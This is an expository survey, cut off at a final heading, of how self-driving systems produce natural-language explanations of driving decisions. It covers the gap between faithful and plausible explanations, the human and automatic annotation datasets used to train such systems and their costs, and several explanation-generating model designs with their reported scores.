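# Natural-language explanations of self-driving decisions, and how to produce them for long drives without human annotation

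## What it means to explain a driving decision in words

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car without continuous control by a person. Some of these systems also produce natural-language explanations, which are sentences about the driving such as "slowing down because the light ahead is red". Passengers may want an explanation immediately, while engineers and accident investigators may want one weeks later. Most systems that write explanations learned to do so from examples. For years, people wrote these examples by watching recorded driving and noting what the car did and why. This takes a lot of time, and the recordings are usually short. Researchers have since automated much of the labelling of short videos, but they have yet to settle the harder question of how far a system can explain a long stretch of driving without human-written explanations to learn from.

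In this example, a self-driving car travels along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A pedestrian walks towards the kerb near a crossing. The car ahead brakes, and the self-driving car slows down too.

### From camera images to a path

Older systems divide the work among separate modules for detecting objects, predicting how they will move, and planning a path. Engineers define what passes between the modules, so they can look up whether the detection module reported a pedestrian. Newer systems are often end-to-end, meaning that neural networks trained together handle everything from sensor data to motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) credits this design with learning from large-scale data without hand-made interfaces. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that the design also removes the interfaces where engineers could test each module.

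The learned system that turns camera images and other inputs into a planned path or control commands is the driving model. Its usual output is a trajectory, a list of timed positions for the next few seconds. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small driving model whose steps are easy to follow. A vision network turns one front-camera image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, with 384 numbers for each patch. A separate list of 384 numbers, the query, starts out holding only the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route instruction (left, right or straight on). Four processing layers then mix information from the patches into the query. From the finished query the model computes 50 candidate trajectories, each as a series of accelerations and turning rates in steps of a quarter of a second. Simple equations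 of motion convert these into positions. The speed *v*, for instance, follows from the acceleration *a* by

*v*(t+1) = max(*v*(t) + *a*(t) · 0.25 s, 0).

If the car at the crossing followed a candidate with a steady deceleration of 2 m/s², it would stop after about 26 metres, within the five seconds that a trajectory covers. Other candidates hold the speed or steer to one side. The model then estimates each candidate's average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories, and selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. During training, the ADE is measured against the path the car took in the recording.

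This procedure chooses the braking candidate because its estimated error is the smallest of the 50. That amounts to a guess that the recorded driver would have braked here, but the procedure doesn't identify what the driver would have braked for, so it gives no reason for braking.

Generally, no single number in the query stands for the pedestrian. Gagvani and colleagues and Motzkus and Bernhard both start from the finding that single units in these networks respond to several unrelated things. Gagvani and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the query as a set of features of which only a few are active at once. They edited camera images by adding pedestrians, adding stop signs or turning green lights red, and noted which features changed. Separately, they increased each feature by hand and measured whether the model braked harder. The two results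 agreed in direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%, and the correlation was 0.172. The features therefore carry some information about pedestrians and signs, but an engineer who knows that a feature responded to a pedestrian still knows rather little about whether the car braked for that pedestrian.

Heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that most affected the output, have a different limit. Motzkus and Bernhard note that they show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. A bright patch over the crossing could mean the model responded to the pedestrian, the painted stripes or the brake lights just beyond.

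The car's behaviour does not always show the reason for its decision either. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to brake from recordings of human driving. One receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recordings well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on, while the second has learned to brake for the pedestrian. This example is an illustration, but the paper also cites measurements of the same pattern in a simulated city. A model that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38). At the crossing, a model that only copies the brake lights ahead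 and a model that responds to pedestrians would both slow down, but they would behave differently if there were a pedestrian and no car ahead.

### Models that write as well as drive

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to also output a trajectory or control commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that go straight from images to actions as largely black boxes, and presents VLAs as a more interpretable successor.

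*Alpamayo-R1* is a VLA of this kind. It takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the decision, and then produces a trajectory of 64 points at ten points a second. Each stage depends on everything before it, so the text can influence the path, but it does not necessarily do so in a given case. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that a trace may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action, and that a model can describe a scene correctly and still output a poor trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) states that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether the text explains the path.

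### Descriptions, justifications and the real cause

An explanation of a driving decision usually has two parts: an action description, which says what the car does ("the car slows down"), and a justification, which says why ("because a pedestrian is about to cross"). *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) asked the people who wrote its examples to give the two parts separately. Anyone with the speed record can check the description, but the justification is harder to check, since "because the car ahead is braking" fits the same record equally well. The trajectory doesn't determine the words either. Tang and colleagues give the example of a trash bin and a stalled car, which are very different in language but call for the same manoeuvre.

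A justification can therefore convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, sets out the established terms for this in research on language software. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it matches how the decision came about. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the model's decision. If the driving model responded only to the brake lights ahead, the explanation "because a pedestrian is about to cross" is plausible, and even true of the street, but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that training a text generator on explanations written by people favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge relies on a software prediction about reoffending.

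Kim and colleagues make a related distinction for driving, based on where an explanation comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the internal state of the driving model, which they call the controller. A rationalization justifies the behaviour after the fact, using the controller's output and the video. In one of their examples, the controller's internal weights highlighted a vehicle in front. The introspective version of their text generator, trained to use the same image regions as the controller, produced "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalizing version, which did not have this constraint, produced "because it's turning to the right". They argue that rationalizations can help people accept the car but are less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

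An explanation can be introspective without being faithful. Kim and colleagues concede that the highly weighted image regions may include some with no causal effect on the controller unless a further step filters those out, so an explanation can draw on the model's internals and still name the wrong cause. Conversely, a rationalization can name the right cause by luck. The people who wrote the training examples had watched videos of human drivers, so their justifications were themselves an onlooker's rationalizations, and no person can write down what went on inside a neural network. Human examples can teach a system what a good reason for braking sounds like, but the link to the model's own decision has to come from another source.

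### One decision, a clip, a whole drive

The smallest thing to explain is a single decision, such as braking. Researchers attach the explanation to a keyframe, the moment in a recording when the car makes the decision. The explanation can cite only what the sensors had picked up by then. If a pedestrian steps onto the road two seconds after the car begins to brake, a label that gives this as the reason for braking is wrong. This error is called future leakage, and *Alpamayo-R1* attributes its presence in earlier datasets to labelling with the entire video in view.

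A clip is a short driving video, typically 5 to 40 seconds long, that researchers treat as one example, and it often contains several decisions. The car might slow, stop at a crossing, wait for a second pedestrian and then follow the car ahead. Explaining the clip then means saying how one decision led to the next. One sentence per moment can fall short, because a car may brake for one thing while steering around another, and the two manoeuvres may start or end at different times. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a training framework from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, records links over time between factors in the scene and the decisions they affect, along with trajectories the car could have taken instead. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) used one-minute sequences from drives of 3 to 13 minutes to try to tell whether the gap to the car ahead had changed because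 another car cut in or because the driver now preferred a different distance. They called this kind of sequential explanation "rather unexplored".

An explanation of a whole drive has to show which decisions mattered and what connects them. It may need to cover why the trip took ten minutes longer than usual, or whether the car brakes late at every crossing. The videos that Kim and colleagues used last about 40 seconds and contain three to four described actions each. At that rate, half an hour of driving contains 135 to 180 actions. Few people would read a list that long, so a useful explanation has to select and combine actions. The driving model is little help with this because it plans only five or six seconds ahead, and the one that Gagvani and colleagues built uses only four seconds of past motion. No single internal state of such a model could contain a reason that spans ten minutes.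 Here, a long sequence means any stretch of driving with several linked decisions, from about a minute to a whole trip.

### Who asks

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists the people who may need explanations, from passengers to insurers, and sorts their questions into types. "What are you doing?" calls for a description of the action, and "why did you do X?" calls for a justification. "Why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?" are about driving that did not happen, so they cannot be answered from a recording alone.

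In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six driving videos, some with crashes or near-crashes, and let them question a researcher who posed as the car's software. The participants asked over 300 questions. They wanted to know the state of the car, and they also contested its decisions. A passenger at the crossing can see the pedestrian, and may really be asking whether the car had detected anyone. A short answer is enough for that, provided the passenger can ask a follow-up question.

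A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over when necessary, needs to predict when the car will fail. In road tests reported in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a driver blamed a traffic cone for a stop. The planning software had stopped the car for a stationary vehicle that did not exist. To predict such failures, the driver needed an explanation that gave the software's actual reason, even though it described the street wrongly.

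Engineers want enough technical detail to repair the fault. Motzkus and Bernhard write that without it, engineers fall back on rounds of new data and retraining, guided mostly by guesswork. An accident investigator may have no witness to ask. Omeiza and colleagues cite the International Telecommunication Union's Molly problem, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone. The investigator needs to know what the car had detected and which rules and signs it acted on, probably for some time before the impact. A merely plausible account could do real harm because it might end the inquiry too soon.

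### What "without human annotation" can mean

Human annotations are explanations or labels that people write or select for recorded driving. Automatic labels come from rules or another model. When researchers say a method works without human annotation, they may mean any of three things.

- No person wrote explanations for this video. The text generator of Kim and colleagues meets this condition whenever it runs on a new recording, although it learned from thousands of explanations that people wrote for other recordings.
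- No person wrote any explanation used in training. People may still have supplied other labels. Echterhoff and colleagues convert each image into scores for named concepts such as "clear skies", and took the names from a language model and from scene descriptions that people had written. Those people described streets, and nobody wrote down why a car had braked.
- No person labelled anything. The sparse features of Gagvani and colleagues come close. Training them required no labels, and groups of features still matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. To test the features on pedestrians, however, the researchers relied on an object detector and a VLM.

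Recorded human driving does not count as annotation in any of these senses, since the driver only drove. Labels from a VLM are harder to classify, because they require no new human work but the VLM learned from text that people wrote, some of it perhaps about driving. Many projects also keep people in the process. *DriveFoundry* uses a VLM to assist with annotation and has experts correct the results, and *Alpamayo-R1* likewise combines automatic labelling with human work. Requiring that no person wrote any explanation used in training is demanding for long drives, because a system that meets this condition cannot simply imitate how a person would sum up half an hour on the road.

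## Collecting explanations from people

Researchers can ask the driver for explanations, or ask people who watch a recording of the drive. They can let people answer in their own sentences or require a fixed format. These choices affect how much each example reveals about the driver's reasons and how many hours of driving a project can cover.

### Onlookers as driving instructors

Kim and colleagues got the examples for their text generator from paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The resulting dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), was published in 2018. Its dashcam videos mostly show city driving. The workers had to know US driving rules and pass a qualification test. Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine being a driving instructor and to say what the driver was doing, especially when the behaviour changed, and why. The workers marked when each action started and ended,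 and could wind the video back and forth to find actions worth explaining. They entered the description and the justification in separate boxes, because workers in a pilot had understood the task better that way.

BDD-X covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos and has over 26,000 annotations, or one for every 10 to 11 seconds of driving. The justifications are more varied than the descriptions, with a vocabulary of 1,668 words against 906, but most of them concern a few things. The word "traffic" appears 7,486 times in the justifications, "light" 6,116 times, and "pedestrian" 649 times. Some justifications are more specific, including one about a car that pulls over to the left to avoid a large pothole on the right.

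To see how far onlookers agree, Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos. In 72% of the videos, the two workers' action counts differed by less than three. This is a loose standard, since a typical video contains three or four actions. Their time spans had an average overlap of 0.63, measured as the time both spans cover divided by the time either covers. The team compared wording using CIDEr, a score that rises with the number of word sequences two sentences share and gives rare sequences more weight. Where the spans overlapped by more than half, descriptions scored 142.6 and justifications 97.5, compared with 39.4 and 28.4 for randomly chosen sentences.

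In 165 cases, both workers wrote the same description, such as "the car slows down", and their justifications scored 200.7 for agreement. A justification taken from a different video with the same description still scored 136.7. Much of the agreement therefore comes from stock reasons for common actions, and would exist even if the workers had paid little attention to the particular street.

### What an onlooker can know

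Kim and colleagues accept that onlookers can't know the driver's thoughts, but argue that the visible evidence is usually enough. For example, a right-turn sign explains why the driver turned right. This is reasonable for signs and red lights, but works less well when the cause is behind the car, out of the front camera's view, or in the driver's plans, such as taking an exit half a kilometre ahead. Visible evidence also can't show which reason the driver acted on when either of two would be enough, as with the pedestrian and the braking car at the crossing. The workers could also wind the video forward, so information from later in the drive could have leaked into their justifications.

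Eye tracking gives onlookers a little more evidence of why a driver acted. In DAAD-X, the dataset presented in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025), annotators watch a video together with data on where the driver was looking. They choose one of 15 statements about the gaze ("gaze is mostly towards front right side") and one or more of 17 about the car and the road. Gaze is stronger evidence against a reason than for one. A driver who never looked towards the kerb probably did not brake for someone standing there, but drivers also look at many things that they don't brake for. Because the lists are fixed, annotators cannot record a reason that isn't on them.

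### Asking the driver

Kim and colleagues thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to have drivers justify all their actions. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a dataset in which drivers justify at least some of them. Thirty experienced drivers and five licensed driving instructors each drove for about 40 minutes on the same 14.5-kilometre route in Brisbane, Australia. The car carried four cameras and a laser scanner. A researcher sat next to the driver, and an engineer in the back marked events as they happened.

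The dataset has 2,050 events. In 804 of them the driver was already thinking aloud, and in 385 the researcher asked for a reason just after the manoeuvre. The engineer flagged the other 861 for later because talking would have been unsafe or impractical. In an interview after the drive, participants watched a 15-second replay of each flagged event and of any other event they had said too little about. They answered up to four questions about what they had done, why, what they had noticed, and what could have happened otherwise. Participants explained 1,273 events during the drive and 1,110 in the interview, including 333 that they explained in both.

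Collecting explanations at the wheel and collecting them in an interview both have drawbacks. Drivers gave shorter explanations at the wheel, with a median of 13 words against 19 in the interview. They had more time in the interview, but the replay also showed them about five seconds of what happened next, so hindsight could influence their answers. The team discarded events that the driver could no longer remember.

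Unlike onlookers, drivers can explain why they chose not to do something. In 9% of the events, drivers explained why they did not change lanes, stop, speed up or slow down when one might have expected it.

Annotators then gave each event an action label and one or more of 32 context labels, such as following a vehicle or obeying a traffic signal. They also marked passages in the drivers' explanations as perception (what the driver noticed), comprehension (what it meant for the driving) or projection (what might happen next), categories from Mica Endsley's account of situational awareness. In an example from Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues, a driver sees the light turning amber, realises it is time to slow down, and worries that a car close behind might not stop in time. A BDD-X worker could have reported the amber light but could not have seen the car behind. Of the drivers' explanations, 89.0%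 contain perception, 93.6% comprehension and 69.1% projection.

The drivers' words are first-hand, but the labels depend on the annotator. One annotator labelled all the events and two others labelled a sample of 303, so about 85% of the published labels come from a single person. In the sample, one of the three found projection in 13.2% of events, while the other two found it in 71.9% and 59.7%. The team attributed the low figure to a different reading of the term and settled the projection labels between the other two annotators.

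The team also trained standard models on the data and tested them on drivers whose events were not in the training set. The first four rows below use macro-F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over all categories, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The last row uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

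| Task | What the best model received | Simple baseline | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect perception, comprehension and projection | Explanation given while driving | 0.881 (most common answer) | 0.914 |
| Name the context, 6 groups | Explanation given while driving | 0.000 (most common answer) | 0.407 |
| Name the context, 32 categories | Explanation | not given | 0.038 |
| Name the action, 10 classes | Video, speed and acceleration | 0.065 (most common answer) | 0.306 |
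| Write the explanation | Action, context, speed and acceleration | 0.115 (random explanation) | 0.238 |

The first score looks high mainly because nearly every explanation contains perception and comprehension. Projection is a better test, and the best model scored 0.863 on it, against a baseline of 0.773. Rare classes lower the action scores. "Slow down" makes up 47.6% of the events, and a model given only the driver's words classified the action correctly 72.8% of the time but had a macro-F1 of 0.289.

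The low score for writing explanations is harder to interpret. Two drivers can give good reasons for the same event in different words, and ROUGE-L would count that as a failure. BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words, but it hardly separates good explanations from bad ones here, because a random explanation scored 0.872 and the best generator 0.895. All the generators were small language models, including GPT-2, and none received the video. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues call the result a lower bound, and it does not show how well a current VLM would do with the images.

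*NARRATE* also comes closer than BDD-X to covering a long sequence of events. Each driver contributed about 59 events from one continuous trip, or one every 41 seconds on average. But the interviewers asked about one event at a time, and never asked drivers what connected the events or how they would sum up the trip.

### Causes as a graph

Explanations written as sentences are hard to compare. "Because the car ahead is braking" and "because someone is crossing" may be rival explanations or two steps in the same chain of causes. *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the sentences with a graph, a set of items with labelled links between them. Experts filled in a graph for each of 2,066 20-second clips.

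The items, or entities, are of five types: the recording car, other road users, traffic lights, traffic objects such as signs and cones, and environments such as roads and crossings. Annotators give each entity a timeline. For the recording car and other road users, they choose actions from a fixed list, such as "decelerate", "yield" or "walk", and mark when each starts and ends. For a traffic light, they mark when it was red, yellow or green.

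Annotators record causes with two kinds of link. A because-of link connects an action to its direct cause, such as a red light, a sign or another road user's action. Annotators must add one for every stop, deceleration and yield by the recording car or another road user. An influenced-by link connects a road user, rather than a particular action, to something that affects their driving for a while without triggering a manoeuvre, such as a speed-limit sign.

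For the crossing example, the entries could look like this:

- Recording car: decelerates from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds, because of the car ahead stopping.
- Car ahead: stops from 5.2 to 11.0 seconds, because of the pedestrian walking.
- Pedestrian: walks from 3.0 to 12.0 seconds.
- Recording car: influenced by a crossing sign from 0 to 6.0 seconds.

The first entry's because-of link leads to the second entry, whose own link leads to the pedestrian, forming a chain of causes. In *CASCADE*, 28% of the clips have a chain of at least two links, and the longest chains have five. The recording car can also be a cause, for example when another driver yields to it.

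With this format, researchers can score a system without a judge, meaning a language model that grades generated explanations. In NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), a judge named AlpaJudge scores each free-text submission between 0 and 1 against a hidden reference. Schmalfuss and colleagues object that such judges are biased and give unstable results. With a graph, an ordinary program can check whether a system predicted the right action at about the right time, and then whether the because-of link leads to the right cause. If a system links the braking directly to the pedestrian, the program can give credit for the pedestrian and mark the car ahead as missing, whereas a judge would have to decide how wrong the sentence is.

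If a system answers in sentences, converting them into a graph can introduce errors. The fixed lists also include a free-text "other" option, which the annotators used for about 500 traffic signs, and a program can't match those entries by type alone.

The graph is also useful for searching. The software that accompanies NVIDIA's *CASCADE* can find every clip in which the car decelerates because of a pedestrian. In NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026), entrants search for recordings that match a written description of such a situation, with the human annotations as the answer key. Searches like these could help answer questions such as whether a car brakes late at every crossing, since the annotations include when the pedestrian appeared and when the car began to slow.

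The experts who filled in the graphs were still onlookers. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe the links as expert attributions, which no experiment has confirmed, and note that the links explain why an action happened but not why an alternative did not. Annotators could mark a cause as unknown, and did so for about 27% of the because-of links that explain other road users' actions (237 of 891), but for only about 3% of those that explain the recording car's own. The car's reasons may usually be visible, or an onlooker may nearly always be able to find something in front of a car that would justify braking. With no driver to ask, the annotations aren't enough to tell which.

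### What the work costs

Schmalfuss and colleagues put the effort at half an hour to two hours of expert time per 20-second clip. An hour of driving makes 180 clips, which would take 90 to 360 hours. The team spent roughly 1,500 hours on annotation and review for about 11.5 hours of video, or around 130 hours per hour of driving, not counting 300 hours of training. They deliberately picked complicated scenes, so a quiet stretch of motorway should take less time. But cutting a trip into clips leaves out any cause that lies more than 20 seconds back, and nobody has yet reported how much work it takes to record those causes.

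Sentences take much less time to collect. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Nu-X, a dataset for which five professional annotators spent 126 hours writing timed descriptions and reasons for nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. A language model then varied the wording, and people checked the result. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of nuScenes as 5.6 hours, so the annotators worked 22 to 23 hours per hour of driving, about a sixth of the average for *CASCADE*.

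*RoboGaze* (2026), a project outside driving, reported nearly the same ratio. Annotators wrote timed descriptions of events in computer-generated videos of robots, and one annotation pass took about 24 times the length of the video. They watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible events, then replayed every event at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. Labelling time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, with a one-minute clip taking five to six times as long as a ten-second one. The 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds took nearly half of the labelling time.

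Using crowdworkers lowers the price of annotation but not the hours it takes. *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) reports paying workers $3 per five videos, or about $8 an hour, to write short paragraphs with a start and end time for each sentence. At that wage and Nu-X's annotation pace, explanations for the 77 hours of video in BDD-X would cost about $14,000. Experts would need around 10,000 hours to produce *CASCADE*-style graphs for the same video.

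A research group can pay for sentences on that scale, but carmakers and their suppliers have far more driving to explain. According to Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* drew on a pool of 80,000 hours of driving for its first stage of training. Writing timed sentences for the whole pool would take about 1.8 million hours, a year's work for some 900 people.

### Who wrote the existing datasets

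Many groups have therefore handed part of the work to machines. Schmalfuss and colleagues compare driving datasets by the origin of their labels, and the main ones fall into these groups:

- **People wrote or chose the labels.** Besides BDD-X and *CASCADE*, this group includes BDD-OIA, which has reasons from a fixed list, and HDD, which has labels for drivers' actions and their causes. DRAMA describes risks in the scene and adds a second cause behind the first, in free text. ROAD follows the actions of all road users but doesn't record causes.
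- **Rules derived the labels from other human work.** People had marked objects or events in the recordings, and software turned their labels into questions, answers or graphs. Examples are NuScenes-QA, Reason2Drive and the nuScenes Knowledge Graph.
- **A model wrote the labels and people checked them.** Examples are *nuReasoning*, CODA-LM, which covers unusual driving situations, and DriveLMM-o1, which has step-by-step reasoning.
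- **Machines produced the labels.** Examples are CoVLA, with captions for 10,000 short scenes, SocioDrive, which includes the car's effect on other road users, and the Chain of Causation labels of *Alpamayo-R1*.

Researchers differ on which data they count as human-labelled. In a similar comparison, Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues list *Alpamayo-R1* as a mixture because people labelled part of it. Schmalfuss and colleagues count it as automatic and mention the human-labelled part, about 10% and not public, in a footnote. They also trace Reason2Drive back to human labels, whereas Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues attribute it to automatic processing and GPT-4.

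For *nuReasoning*, a model from Google wrote the reasons for 20-second clips, and experts checked every label, agreeing with 84.69% of them before making corrections. The experts could see whether a reason fitted the scene and the car's path, but like the BDD-X workers, they could not know what the driver was thinking. Huang and colleagues therefore present the labels as explanations of the observed decisions, not as the driver's intentions.

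## Training a separate model to write the explanation

From 2018, researchers used human-written explanations to train text generators, which they attached to a driving model or trained alongside one. The driving model chose the path, and the text normally didn't affect that choice. Many newer models write a reason before they choose a path. The older design still has an advantage, because engineers can add a text generator to a driving model that already works.

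### Matching the text to the controller's image regions

Kim and colleagues built their system in two parts and trained the controller first. A convolutional network turns the four latest dashcam frames into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers for each region. For every region *i* at time *t*, the controller computes an attention weight α, and the 240 weights add up to 1. It then forms a weighted sum of the regions,

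*y*(t) = Σᵢ α(t,i) · *x*(t,i),

where *x* stands for a region's 64 numbers. From this sum and the car's recent motion, it predicts the acceleration and the change of course. A region with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the weights form a map of the places that may have influenced the decision.

Training penalised errors in the two predictions and the entropy of the map, which measures how widely the weights are spread. A heavier entropy penalty makes the map sparser and easier to read, but the predictions become less accurate. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 100 increased the mean error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

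The team then froze the controller and trained the text generator on BDD-X. For each frame in the video of one annotated action, the generator receives a weighted sum of image regions and the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. It writes the action description, a separator and the justification as one sequence, weighting the frames by their relevance to each new word.

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the generator. With strong alignment, the generator uses the controller's own weighted sums. With weak alignment, it computes its own attention weights, but training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's map:

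*L*ₐ = λₐ Σₜ Σᵢ α_c(t,i) · [log α_c(t,i) − log α_j(t,i)].

Here α_c are the controller's weights, α_j are the generator's, and λₐ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the controller at the crossing puts 0.7 of its weight on the brake lights ahead, 0.2 on the pedestrian and 0.1 elsewhere, while the generator puts 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the same regions. The divergence is then 0.63, and to reduce it, training shifts the generator's weights towards the brake lights. The rationalizing version also computes its own weights, but without the penalty.

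All three versions use the usual text loss, which is low when the generator gives a high probability to the annotator's next word. Alignment affects which parts of the image the generator uses, but the generator still learns what to write about those parts from the annotators' sentences.

On CIDEr, which measures how closely wording matches the annotators', the justifications scored 62.0 for rationalization, 66.1 for strong alignment and 69.5 for weak alignment. The two aligned scores come from a controller trained with a penalty that made its map sparse. Without the penalty, they were 62.2 and 64.2, so alignment helped mainly when the map was concentrated on a few places.

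Human judges found less of a difference. Three judges rated each of 250 justifications, and the team counted one as correct if at least two judges did. The rates were 64.0% for rationalization, 62.4% for strong alignment and 66.0% for weak alignment. Weak alignment beat rationalization by five justifications, which could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment did worse because the controller also gives weight to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could be, and this may confuse the generator.

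Alignment brought the text slightly closer to what annotators wrote. Neither test measured whether the text mentioned what the controller had responded to, and Kim and colleagues call the gain an improvement in plausibility.

### Combining perception with the decision

*Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues, 2020) argues that an explanation needs information from both the output and the middle layers of the driving model. The output contains the decision but not its cause, and different causes can lead to the same planned path. The middle layers still carry information about possible causes, such as a red light or a pedestrian.

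Their driving model passes seven seconds of front-camera video through five blocks of layers and predicts the car's positions over the next two seconds. An explanation module combines these positions, *m*, with averaged features from one of the blocks, *v*. In its basic form, it scores each possible cause *i* as

score(i) = *m*ᵀ *T*ᵢ *v*,

where *T*ᵢ is a table of learned weights with one entry for every pairing of a position value and a feature. The score can therefore reward a combination, such as a path that ends in a stop together with features typical of a red light. The full tables made the driving predictions worse, so the team used a compressed form that did not.

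The design was tested on the cause labels in HDD, which has 104 hours of driving. The metric was mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the frames with a given cause above the rest, averaged over all causes. A perfect score is 100. Features from the third block scored highest, at 51.0, compared with 48.4 for a simpler model that did not use the predicted path. Earlier blocks did worse than the simpler model, probably because their features are too basic to identify a cause. Scores varied widely by cause, from 81.9 for red lights to 27.2 for crossing pedestrians and 12.2 for parked vehicles.

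No annotator can know a driving model's reasons, so the team assumed that a network that learns to imitate a human driver has the same reasons as the driver. This assumption can fail, as with the network described by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, which brakes whenever a dashboard light comes on. An explanation module attached to that network could still learn to give a pedestrian as the reason for braking, if the network's middle layers contain some information about the pedestrian.

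### Training captions and control together

Kim and colleagues freeze the image features after the controller has learned to drive, but features learned for steering may not be suitable for writing explanations. *ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains both tasks at once. One video network processes 32 frames from an annotated action and passes the result to two output networks, or heads. The text head writes a description and then a justification, while the control head estimates the car's speed and course at each frame. The training loss is the sum of the two heads' losses, so both tasks shape the shared network.

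Removing the control head lowered the justification score from 102.6 to 89.7. Giving the text head the speed and course as extra input instead produced a score of 97.2. Joint training also reduced the error in estimated speed from 3.4 to 2.5 m/s but left the error in course about the same.

ADAPT's control head estimates the car's speed rather than choosing it. It receives video of the same moments whose speed it has to estimate, so it can infer the motion from the images. The text head doesn't receive these estimates. ADAPT can therefore explain any dashcam video, whoever was driving, but its text has no direct link to a decision.

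The CIDEr scores for justifications on BDD-X show how quickly the text improved:

| What produced the justification | Score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence every time, "because the light is red" | 59.5 |
| Kim and colleagues, rationalization | 62.0 |
| Kim and colleagues, weak alignment | 69.5 |
| Ben-Younes and colleagues, last block only | 92.1 |
| Ben-Younes and colleagues, two blocks combined | 97.3 |
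| Jin and colleagues, text head only | 89.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, text and control heads | 102.6 |

Ben-Younes and colleagues included the fixed sentence as a baseline, and it scored within ten points of the best result from 2018. They got most of their own improvement using the last block alone, so it probably comes more from a stronger video network than from combining layers. When two BDD-X workers annotated the same action, their justifications scored about 97.5 against each other. By 2023, generated justifications resembled an annotator's about as closely as two annotators' resembled each other, though this comparison is rough because the 97.5 comes from different videos.

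Judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's justifications, compared with 66.0% for weak alignment in 2018. These rates are not comparable, because ADAPT's judges saw the correct action description next to each justification and the earlier judges did not. When ADAPT's judges saw the model's own description instead, they accepted 82.7% of the full sentences.

### Choosing reasons from a fixed list

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, had the network choose reasons from a list, so it didn't have to learn grammar as a freely writing generator does. For their dataset, BDD-OIA, they selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning or changing lane to the left, and turning or changing lane to the right. They also marked which of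 21 reasons applied, including reasons against an action, such as a solid line on the left.

The network uses only the last image of each clip. An object detector proposes objects, a selector picks the ten most likely to matter, and the network combines them with features of the whole scene. It then predicts the actions and the reasons together, with the loss

*L* = *L*_A + λ *L*_E,

where *L*_A measures errors in the actions, *L*_E measures errors in the reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count.

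Training the network to predict reasons improved its action predictions. The overall F1 score for actions was 0.675 when the reasons had no weight in the training loss (λ = 0) and rose steadily to 0.734 when they had the same weight as the actions (λ = 1). Turns and lane changes to the left gained the most, from 0.419 to 0.630, while stopping improved only from 0.758 to 0.781. Left and right manoeuvres are rarer in the data, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the reasons help the network learn from few examples.

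The predicted reasons were much less accurate than the predicted actions, with an overall F1 of 0.422, or 0.208 when every reason counts equally. They also depended little on the selected objects. Replacing those objects with random ones lowered the score for actions to 0.709, but the score for reasons only fell to 0.413. A reason such as "obstacle: person" may therefore come from the general look of a street rather than from a particular person. The same network predicts both the action and the reason, and the experiment does not show that it uses the reason to choose the action.

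### Writing from structured records

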